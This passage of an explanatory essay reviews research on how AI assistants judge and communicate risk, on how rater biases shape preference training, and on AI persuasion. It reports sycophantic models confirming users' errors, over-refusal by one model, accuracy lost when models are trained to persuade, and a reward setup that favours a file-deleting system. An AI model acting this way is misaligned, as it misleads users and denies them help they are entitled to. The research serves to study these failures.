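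Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals. The version given some tasks with known goals averaged 89.5% of the maximum, compared with 67.0% for assuming that the character made no errors and 79.7% for assuming that it made only random ones. Another version had no tasks with known goals but started by assuming that the character was close to rational, and it averaged 86.4%. Without that starting assumption, the average fell to 2.6%, about what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

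The averages hide a less encouraging result for judgements of risk. Some of the characters overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go wrong:

| Character | Assume no errors | Assume random errors | Learn the bias from known goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, also makes random errors | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
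| Underconfident, also makes random errors | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% |

For all four, learning the bias did not outperform the better of the two simple assumptions. It was the safer method for a designer who didn't know which assumption to make, but most of its average advantage over assuming random errors came from characters prone to temptation, including some who planned detours to avoid it. The neural network was also an imprecise planner. When the character made no errors, an exact planner that assumed no errors scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network. Shah and colleagues concluded that this imprecision reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it.

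Better networks might fix that, but the method also assumes that people make the same errors in similar tasks, which is a harder problem. The students in the causes-of-death study overestimated deaths from botulism and underestimated deaths from diabetes, so a machine that learned their bias from one hazard would have corrected their estimate for the other in the wrong direction.

If a machine knows a person's bias, it can use that bias to infer their preferences. Suppose an assistant is estimating how badly a loss would hurt its user, and has narrowed the answer to the equivalent of losing either $5,000 or $20,000. The chance of the loss is 1 in 1,000 and insurance costs $50. A buyer who weighs probabilities accurately values the policy at $5 or $20 and refuses it either way, so the assistant learns nothing from the refusal. A buyer who gives the chance a weight of 0.0084 values the policy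 at $42 or $168 and buys it only in the second case, so the assistant can infer the answer from the choice. But if the assistant assumes the buyer is unbiased, it will conclude from a purchase that the loss would hurt as much as losing at least $50,000.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found both effects in simulations. They gave simulated people various biases, such as short-sightedness or optimism, and measured how much a machine could learn about their goals. When the machine knew the bias, almost every type, at some strength, made the goals easier to infer. For example, simulated drivers who looked far ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the machine learned almost nothing about their goals. Short-sighted drivers behaved differently if they cared a lot about speed, and the machine learned about half of what there was to know. The only type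 that never helped was a distorted sense of gains and losses taken from Kahneman and Tversky. This version did not distort probabilities, so it doesn't test the weighting in the $84 example.

When the machine assumed that a biased person made only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. A machine that assumed the right type of bias in the person but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed random errors. This helps designers, who are more likely to know that people overweight small risks than to know by how much.

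Recent work is closer to how developers train AI systems. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) built probability weighting and extra weight for losses into a program that learns from comparisons. The program links scores to choices with the same formula as an ordinary reward model. Simulated users compared possible moves for a simulated robot among pedestrians, where collisions are rare, and some of these users distorted risks as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did.

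With those users, the new program chose better moves as it saw more comparisons. A standard program, which assumed that users chose by expected utility, made worse mistakes however many comparisons it saw. Because its assumption was wrong for these users, it treated their caution as part of what they valued. The standard program did better with users who did choose by expected utility. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave tests with real people to later research. Their simulated users also had the correct probabilities, so the experiment tests whether a program can distinguish how users weight probabilities from what they value, but not whether it can distinguish that weighting from false beliefs.

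An assistant that identifies the right type of bias may still misjudge very rare dangers. Tung and colleagues use a weighting formula by the economist Drazen Prelec, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^g). With g at 0.69, it gives a 10% chance a weight of 17%, as the formula in the $84 example does. But it gives a 1-in-1,000 chance a weight of 0.0225, which would make the policy worth $225. The two formulas give nearly the same weights for the risks that experimenters usually study, but their weights for the 1-in-1,000 risk differ by a factor of 2.7. An assistant could fit either formula to thousands of ordinary choices and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

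People's errors can also shrink as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that watches someone who chooses badly at first and then improves. It proves that some methods will learn the person's preferences in this situation and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The approach suits a commuter trying out routes better than a homeowner facing a 1-in-1,000 risk, who will probably never get the experience that would correct the error.

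### Asking the buyer

An AI assistant can talk to the person, unlike the programs that watched characters on a grid. Three questions would usually distinguish between the explanations for the $84 payment: how likely the buyer thinks the loss is, how much they would pay once they know the true chance, and how much they would pay if the chance were another stated figure. The table shows the answers to expect from each kind of buyer, with those for the buyer who overweights calculated from Tversky and Kahneman's formula.

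| Question | False belief | Overweights the true chance | Strong dislike of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the loss? | 1 in 119 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most they would pay after learning it is 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $84 | $84 |
| Most they would pay if the stated chance were 1 in 100 | $100 | About $400 | $840 |

The first two questions identify a false belief, and the third separates overweighting from dislike. Overweighting shrinks as the probability rises, whereas somebody who minds the loss 8.4 times as much as other people should do so at any probability. (The $840 assumes that paying a premium of this size isn't itself a hardship.)

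Real buyers will often have more than one of these reasons for paying. If a buyer would pay $84 before learning the true chance and $42 afterwards, half of the original price came from a false belief. If the other half comes from overweighting, we should expect the buyer to pay around $255 to remove a 1-in-100 chance, and if it comes from dislike, $420. Asking for these two further prices gives the machine information that the original order lacked.

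None of the answers is fully reliable. People may give a round number when asked for a probability, and questionnaires about risk attitudes have their own problems. A buyer who distrusts the assistant may hear "1 in 1,000" and go on believing 1 in 119. The price would then stay at $84, and the assistant would mistake an unchanged belief for a preference. To guard against this, the assistant can ask the buyer again how likely the loss is after giving the figure.

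Telling people the odds before they choose removes most of the doubt about what they believe the odds to be. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2019) included lotteries with real prizes in a representative survey of households. On average, people overweighted unlikely outcomes. The more they did so, the less widely they spread their investments and the more they tended to pick shares that resemble lottery tickets. Dimmock and colleagues conclude that these investments reflect preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability or limited financial knowledge. This is evidence against treating every such choice as an arithmetic mistake. It is weaker evidence that people would defend their choices, because someone can be good at arithmetic and still have the blurred sense of small probabilities that Tong and colleagues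 describe.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the buyer's answers, since answering a question is a kind of behaviour too. In principle, the buyer could be lying consistently, or could want something different the moment they learn the odds. To use the answers, an assistant has to assume that people mostly say what they believe, and that a corrected figure changes their estimate of the danger but not their aims. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming a particular formula for the buyer's errors, and people rely on them in almost every conversation.

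### Rare disasters in training ratings

Developers who train a model on human ratings seldom ask such questions. They record which of two answers a rater preferred. Raters usually learn how a model behaves by reading examples of its output, and people who learn about a risk from examples tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. Raters may therefore underweight catastrophes they almost never see.

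Suppose a bold version of an AI system finishes tasks faster than a cautious version but deletes a user's files once in every 1,000 tasks. A rater who reviews 200 of the bold version's tasks has an 82% chance (0.999 to the power of 200) of never seeing a deletion, in which case the bold version will seem better to them.

Collecting enough ratings to include the disasters would not fully solve the problem, because a comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not how strongly. Say that 60% of raters prefer the bold version when nothing goes wrong. The reward model's formula turns this into a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. When the bold version deletes the files, 99% of raters prefer the cautious one, which is a lead of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, in the other direction. The bold version's average lead over 1,000 tasks is then:

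0.999 × 0.405 − 0.001 × 4.6 ≈ 0.40

Training would favour the bold version, and the deletion would hardly affect the result. For the two versions to score equally, the deletion would have to lower the score by about 405 points instead of 4.6. No realistic number of comparisons could establish a gap that large, since even a million raters who all preferred the cautious version would support a gap of only about 14 points. The raters may think losing their files is ten thousand times worse than waiting a little longer, but they can't express that through their ratings.

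Raters can also give rare risks too much weight. When they compare two pieces of advice about insurance, they read a description of a danger, and people tend to overweight rare dangers that are described to them. A model could therefore learn to be too cautious in what it tells people about rare risks and too careless about rare failures in its own work. More ratings of the same kind would not correct either problem.

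Shah, Chan, Tung and their colleagues all used simulated people, so none of them measured how real raters treat rare catastrophes or how much of any bias reaches a deployed model. The claim that raters underweight rare catastrophes when training AI systems is therefore a prediction from laboratory research on how people learn about risks. A developer could test it by having two groups of raters compare the same bold and cautious systems, and telling only one group how often the bold system deletes files. If the informed group preferred the cautious system much more often, raters without that information had been underestimating the danger.

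Developers could also ask raters to judge only how bad a loss is, not how often it happens. They could deliberately show raters a deletion, ask how many hours of saved time would make up for it, and multiply the answer by a failure rate measured in separate tests.

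## Do AI systems judge risks better than people?

An assistant that talks someone out of an $84 insurance policy has to be right about the risk. If the true chance of losing the $10,000 is 1 in 119, then $84 is a fair price and the correction harms the person. The case for correcting people therefore depends on the assistant being more accurate than they are, which researchers have only partly tested.

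Judging a risk involves estimating how likely a loss is, deciding how bad it would be, and choosing whether to insure against it or take the chance. Skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at the others. For example, a calculator can work out the expected loss from a 0.001 chance of losing $10,000, but it can't estimate that chance. Most research on language models has tested the third task, choosing, which is the easiest to score.

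### Choosing when the odds are known

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between pairs of gambles. Some versions stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble and left the reader to work out the odds. The researchers also swapped the order of the gambles, framed them as gains or losses, and varied whether they asked for an explanation. They compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher expected payoff.

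The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading models trained for mathematical reasoning (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the imaginary agent's. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5 with the agent, and their choices often changed when the same gambles appeared in a different order. The human participants' correlation with the agent was only 0.14. Neither group of models chose much like people, since the highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42.

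The human figure exaggerates how badly people choose. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues think their selection probably brought out the differences between people's choices and those that maximize expected payoff. A person can also reasonably accept a lower expected payoff in exchange for safety. The experiment does show that reasoning models can calculate expected payoffs and choose accordingly, even when the wording changes.

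All the leading models followed expected payoffs less closely when they saw past payoffs instead of stated odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, followed expected payoffs more closely when they saw past payoffs. An assistant that works from a household's records or a log of past failures will also see past outcomes instead of stated odds.

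Newer models calculate expected value more often. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of between 5 and 15 tokens, and measured the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. A score of 9.5 counts as risk neutral because the offers rose one token at a time, so a model that refused 9 but accepted 10, the gamble's expected value, scored 9.5. Earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when they received all the offers together or reasoned in writing before answering, both of which make the expected value easier to compute.

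Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its switching point moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the offers together or one at a time, while those of three other leading models didn't move. It was also strongly cautious in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one, it managed a teachers' pension fund and could take either a certain return of 6% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%. It calculated that the gamble had the higher average return but took the 6%, explaining that the fund owed fixed pensions and that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice. But a human trustee could give the same reason, so choosing the option with the lower expected value doesn't prove bad judgement.

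An assistant's usual job is to choose for somebody else. In another test, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models who would receive the tokens:

| Model | Switching point for itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

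Kimi K3 apparently treated people as cautious, and GPT-5.6 Sol treated them as risk neutral. Both assumptions would be wrong about many users, and neither was based on asking them how much risk they would accept.

Both models were more risk averse when the stakes were higher. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the gamble's expected value to avoid the risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, this discount grew from 10% to 24%. A trial with small sums would therefore not show how an assistant handles a house purchase. All these gambles had even odds, so they provide no direct evidence about how the models treat rare dangers.

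### Human-looking caution

A model can give the same cautious answer as a person for a different reason. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 28 models with the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4, then 1/8 × $8), so with no limit on tosses the expected payoff is infinite. Yet people offer to pay only a small amount to play.

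Most of the models did the same. When their settings allowed some randomness in their answers, 26 of the 28 named a finite price, and the median was $10. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which cut the expected payoff to $21. The limited game is the original without its largest prizes, so nobody should pay more for it. But 26 of the 28 models bid in line with the $21. Since at least half had offered $10 or less for the unlimited game, at least 12 of them must have bid more for the worse game.

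A plausible explanation is that the models can use the expected value of the limited game, but can't do so in the unlimited one and instead give the kind of number people usually give. When prompted to answer as a human, the models often bid less, but most of the pattern remained. An assistant that seems as cautious as its user in one decision may therefore drop that caution in the next if the calculation is easier.

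Researchers have also fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to models' choices, with unstable results. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a series of lotteries designed for people. For two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, the formula predicted the choices too poorly for the fitted values to be very informative. Among the others, the probability-weighting number g ranged from 0.58 to 3.6, compared with 0.69 for people. These differences greatly change the weight given to rare dangers. With Mistral 7B's g of 0.577, the $84 policy would be worth about $180, and with GPT-5-Mini's 2.888, a small fraction of a cent.

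These prices are extrapolations. The experimenters also forbade GPT-5-Mini to calculate expected values, so its figure doesn't describe its normal behaviour. The method gives unstable results even with human data. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of the theory to the same people's choices and got weighting numbers of 0.13 and 0.79, though both versions fitted about equally well. A fitted number is therefore poor evidence that a model overweights rare dangers as people do.

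Observed behaviour is steadier. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play thousands of hands of poker. When each model played copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered roughly 18% to 23%. When the models played each other, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious. In those games, GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands and Gemini 8%, although Gemini won more chips per winning hand.

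A player that bets boldly may be more willing to take risks, or it may think its cards are better. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated these explanations by asking six models and 100 people to rate the danger in a situation before choosing what to do. The situations involved flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money. Five of the models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

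The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's. People who choose an assistant are therefore also choosing an attitude to risk, probably without knowing it, and some won't find an assistant whose attitude matches their own. Neither study shows that the models' steady attitudes are good, since a model can consistently take too much risk.

### Estimating how likely a loss is

Probability estimates are calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires a record of which events happened.

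In an early test with discouraging results, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) compared models' risk scores for individual cases with actual outcomes. On many of the 31 datasets, the scores from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B were consistently too high or consistently too low. More confident predictions tended to be more accurate, which could help an assistant decide when to give no estimate. Both models are small, and newer ones have long since surpassed them.

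Panels of models did much better in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). They predicted how often an AI agent would succeed at a set of cybersecurity problems, given descriptions of the agents and the other agents' success rates. On average, their estimates were miscalibrated by only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. However, the models had comparable results to work from, which somebody assessing a new danger may not have.

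An error of 1.6 points makes little difference to an estimate of 40%, but it would ruin an estimate of a rare danger. It would raise an estimate of 0.1% to 1.7%, and the expected loss in the insurance example from $10 to $170. The usual scores for forecasts change very little with such mistakes. The Brier score, one of the most common, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.1% worsens the expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. A model could therefore have the best score in a comparison of forecasters while overestimating every rare danger tenfold.

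Assistants must also communicate their estimates accurately, and they often describe risks in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) scored models on how well their wording conveyed a likelihood. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and two versions of Qwen3 scored 0.78 and 0.70, but the other models generally did poorly. No model scored above 0.40 at conveying how uncertain an estimate was.

Ordinary words may be too coarse to describe rare dangers. Wang and colleagues list the percentages that people attach to fourteen common phrases, and the lowest is 10%, for "very unlikely" and "highly unlikely". A user who hears a 1-in-1,000 chance described as very unlikely may take it to mean 10%, which is a hundred times too high, so the assistant should state the number.

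### Judging how bad the outcome would be

Models can also go wrong about the harm. In *From collective human opinions to AI algorithms* (2026), Liu, Guo and Wan had 60 people rate the risk of 60 health behaviours and collected 30 sets of ratings from GPT-4. The model rated the risks higher than the people did. It did so mainly by treating the consequences as more severe, with little exaggeration of how likely they were. (The experiment went on to test how people responded to the model's advice, which the next section covers.)

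Liu and colleagues call this overestimation, but they compared the model's ratings with people's opinions. The causes-of-death study found that people greatly underestimate deaths from diabetes and heart disease, so the model could have been closer to the truth when it rated unhealthy habits as more serious. The 30 sets of ratings also came from one model, so any error in its training would recur in all of them. The finding is still useful because the disagreement was about how bad the illness would be, and telling a user the correct probability won't resolve that.

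Models can also understate severity, which could be fatal for a patient who needs immediate treatment. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions, and researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai then tested whether it recognised emergencies. Dennstädt writes in *ChatGPT Health* that the possible recommendations ranged from treatment at home, to an appointment in the next few weeks, to an immediate trip to the emergency room. According to Gizmodo, the service recommended less urgent care than the case required in 52% of the emergencies.

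A model can overestimate the danger of one kind of problem and underestimate the other, whether a habit that slowly damages health or a sudden emergency, so the two findings together don't show that models judge severity about right. The 52% also doesn't show that patients would do better alone. Testing that would require people with the same symptoms to decide for themselves whether to go to hospital.

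### Why rare dangers are the hardest test

Suppose an assistant estimates the yearly chance of a loss at 1 in 10,000, and its user estimates it at 1 in 1,000. How many cases would it take to show which estimate was right?

A hundred cases would be almost useless, because both would expect to see no losses. After 1,000 cases without a loss, the user's figure would look doubtful but far from refuted, as a 1-in-1,000 danger has a 37% chance of producing no losses in that time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). To keep the chance of a wrong verdict below about 5% whichever of them is right, an observer needs around 6,300 cases:

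| True chance | Losses expected in 6,300 cases | Chance of three or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.3 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.63 | 3% |

Three or more losses would favour the user's estimate, and two or fewer would favour the assistant's. The comparison is easy because the two estimates differ by a factor of ten. Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 2,000 with the same confidence would take more than 30,000 cases.

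One household would need 6,300 years to collect the evidence. A company that insured a million similar households could collect it in under three days, if customers reported their losses promptly and a loss in one home did not make losses in others more likely. An AI maker with access to such records could estimate the risk far better than any customer could from their own experience. Records from many customers would not help it estimate a danger that has never happened or one that would strike every household at once.

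When records are scarce, a model has to rely more on what people have written, and people write more about dramatic events, as the newspaper in the causes-of-death study did. A model that judged how common a danger is by how often it appeared in the training text would therefore rank dangers wrongly. Models are also trained on mortality tables and medical journals, which may correct this error for well-documented causes of death. But a new chemical or an unusual kind of accident may have plenty of alarming coverage and no mortality statistics.

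Training can give a model a tendency to warn. Suppose the raters who score a model's answers consider a missed danger 100 times as bad as a needless warning. The model will then score best by warning whenever the chance of harm, p, satisfies 100 × p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/101, or about 1%. When p is near that threshold, about 99 in 100 warnings will be unnecessary. This can be a sensible policy, and the model's estimate of the risk may be accurate, but a user who takes the warning to mean that harm is likely will overestimate the risk.

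No one knows how much of models' caution comes from such training. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest the training is one reason leading models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but the models may also be copying a similar habit in people. Claude Opus 5.5, which they tested later, very often refused to answer. Refusing keeps the model from recommending something dangerous, but it leaves the user's own estimate unchanged.

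### Experts and the same standard

Supporters of correction often use experts as the standard for good judgement, but experts can be badly wrong about rare disasters too. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers estimated about 1 in 100, while managers' estimates were as low as 1 in 100,000.

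The 24 earlier flights had all returned safely. Even with a 1-in-100 chance of disaster on each flight, there was a 79% chance of that happening, so the record shouldn't have reassured the managers, though it may have. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended in disaster. The engineers' figure implied one or two disasters over that many flights, while under the managers' figure the chance of two or more was about one in a million.

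People with no programme to defend can be overconfident too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades and found that they were generally surer than their results justified. Weather forecasters do much better at estimating the chance of rain. They make the same kind of forecast every day and find out by the next day whether it rained, whereas a shuttle manager could work for years without learning that an estimate was a thousand times too low.

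A language model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it should correct somebody about a particular danger, just as an expert's title is. The developer has to test the model on that kind of risk, comparing it with the people who would otherwise decide and giving it the information they have. So far, the evidence that models do better than people is strongest for calculating consistently with stated odds. Models have also estimated probabilities accurately in a narrow field when given comparable results. Nobody has shown that they are generally better at estimating rare dangers.

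In the insurance example, whether the assistant judges the risk better than the buyer depends on the source of the 1 in 1,000 figure. If it comes from the records of tens of thousands of similar homes, the assistant's estimate is very probably better, unless the buyer knows something that isn't in the records, such as that the cellar floods every spring. If the assistant produced the figure from its general training, it should tell the buyer so and give a range. It may be right that the buyer is too worried, but it has no track record to support that judgement.

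## What happens to people's judgement when an AI corrects or agrees with them

How much an AI's risk estimate helps or harms someone depends on its accuracy and on whether they believe it. An assistant that leaves the decision to the user can state its estimate, argue for it, or agree with whatever the user already thinks. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but most of the experiments concerned politics, personal conflicts or invented diseases rather than real, rare dangers.

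### Stating the estimate

People may be more open to an AI's advice when the danger is serious. In the second experiment of their health-risk study, Liu and colleagues asked 60 people to judge which health behaviours were less risky, gave them advice from either an AI or a group of peers, and let them change their answers. Participants preferred the peers' advice when the behaviours posed little threat. This preference disappeared for more threatening behaviours, and people who accepted advice that contradicted them changed their beliefs more when it came from the AI. In the first experiment, GPT-4 rated the risks higher than people did. If its ratings were too high, this kind of influence would make people worry needlessly.

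The form of an estimate affects whether people can use it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Many people, including doctors, conclude that a woman with a positive result has about an 80% chance of cancer. They ignore how rare the disease is, an error called base-rate neglect.

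Natural frequencies make the answer easier to see by counting people in one imagined group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7%. Von Felten and colleagues also cite research in which icon arrays (grids of small figures with the affected ones coloured in) reduced base-rate neglect and improved medical judgements of risk.

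An assistant could show the insurance buyer a grid of 1,000 houses with one coloured in. This might help a buyer who can't picture a 0.1% chance, but it may not remove probability weighting. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment still overweighted small chances when the computer displayed the odds and the expected value.

Von Felten and colleagues tested how skewed AI advice affects people's judgement. They asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten symptoms that don't clearly distinguish the three. The researchers told them that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two AI systems, first alone and then again after seeing the system's diagnosis. One system was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, while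 about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that both systems were right exactly half the time.

Before receiving any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they had not ignored its rarity. They chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from the balanced system cut the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed system raised them by more than half. Participants also answered each case before seeing the advice for it, and these first answers drifted towards dengue as they worked with the skewed system and away from it as they worked with the balanced one.

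The human and machine biases did not cancel out. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the biases compounded, but that seems too strong for dengue, because participants had barely neglected its rarity to begin with. They seem instead to have picked up the system's error. The researchers added the analysis of drift after registering their plans, so it needs repeating with a larger group.

Participants adopted the skewed system's error even though they mostly resisted its advice. When they were wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced system. Distrusting an adviser doesn't seem to stop people from getting a false impression of what is common from it.

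### Arguing for the estimate

An AI that argues for a position can change people's minds much more than most human persuaders can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares the average change in their ratings with the change among people who chatted to an AI about something unrelated.

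| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours each. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

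The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When limited to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants hardly noticed when more of the claims were false, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

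If this carries over to judgements of danger, an assistant could be as convincing when its estimate is wrong as when it is right. Suppose it tells a homeowner that the yearly chance of a flood is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. It might support the wrong figure with thirty facts about drainage, rainfall and river defences, most of them true. The homeowner would have no easy way to find the mistake and might come away feeling better informed.

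In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The standard GPT-4o produced similar changes. But arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

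Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall almost unchanged, at 11.0. Sometimes the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. This kind of safeguard would probably help the homeowner less, because it relies on the model being able to identify false claims. An assistant that had miscalculated the flood risk would present the wrong figure as accurate without detecting the error.

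Training a model to persuade can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to lower their accuracy. It was the largest of these studies, with 76,977 people and 19 models. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The falsehoods didn't seem to help, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. They were more likely a side effect of making more claims. A developer who rewarded an assistant for changing users' minds about risk could therefore make it less accurate without intending to.

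The effects of persuasion fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An assistant that persuades someone not to buy unnecessary insurance might therefore have to do so again at the next renewal. Fading also limits the harm from a single conversation in which the assistant is wrong, but these experiments don't establish what happens when someone hears the same wrong estimate from an assistant every week.

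### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user already thinks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured its effects on people thinking about their conflicts with others. Sycophantic replies raised participants' rating of how right they had been by 1.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.53 points. Participants also rated these replies 0.38 points higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 0.51 points more inclined to use it again. Each effect was three to nine times its standard error, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

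People also seek out agreement. In another study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who could choose between AI systems chose a sycophantic one over more balanced alternatives. They chose it because they found the conversation easier and felt better understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

These preferences explain why training on user approval favours sycophancy. Suppose a nervous flyer asks whether planes are dangerous, a habitual speeder asks whether speeding is, and each compares a reply that agrees with them to one that corrects them. If most such users prefer agreement, the reward model will score agreeing replies higher, and training will push the language model towards them. Because the reward model scores each reply together with the user's message, it can learn to reward agreement whatever the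 user believes.

This problem differs from the shared biases described earlier. The flyer exaggerates a danger and the speeder plays one down, so a model that learned the average of their views might be roughly accurate, but one that has learned to agree with people confirms each person's mistake.

An AI's agreement can reinforce a mistake, because people may take it as evidence. Suppose the insurance buyer thinks the chance of the loss is equally likely to be 1 in 119 or 1 in 1,000. The average is 0.0047, so a risk-neutral buyer would pay up to $47. The assistant then calls the policy a sensible precaution. If the buyer assumes it would say so 80% of the time when the danger is high but only 20% of the time when it is low, the 1 in 119 chance becomes 80% likely and the most they would pay rises to $69. But a sycophantic assistant would have praised the policy either way, so its reply is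 no evidence about the danger and the buyer should still pay no more than $47.

Deferring is therefore not neutral if the system also endorses the user's judgement. An assistant can buy the policy without calling it wise, but a user who expects to hear about any mistake may read its silence as approval. The assistant can avoid this by saying, "I estimate the chance at 1 in 1,000, but I'll buy it if you still want it." These two studies dealt with conflicts and personal dilemmas rather than dangers, so they don't show how much agreement would increase a person's fear or appetite for risk. It is still reasonable to worry that it would, because agreement made people more confident that they were right.

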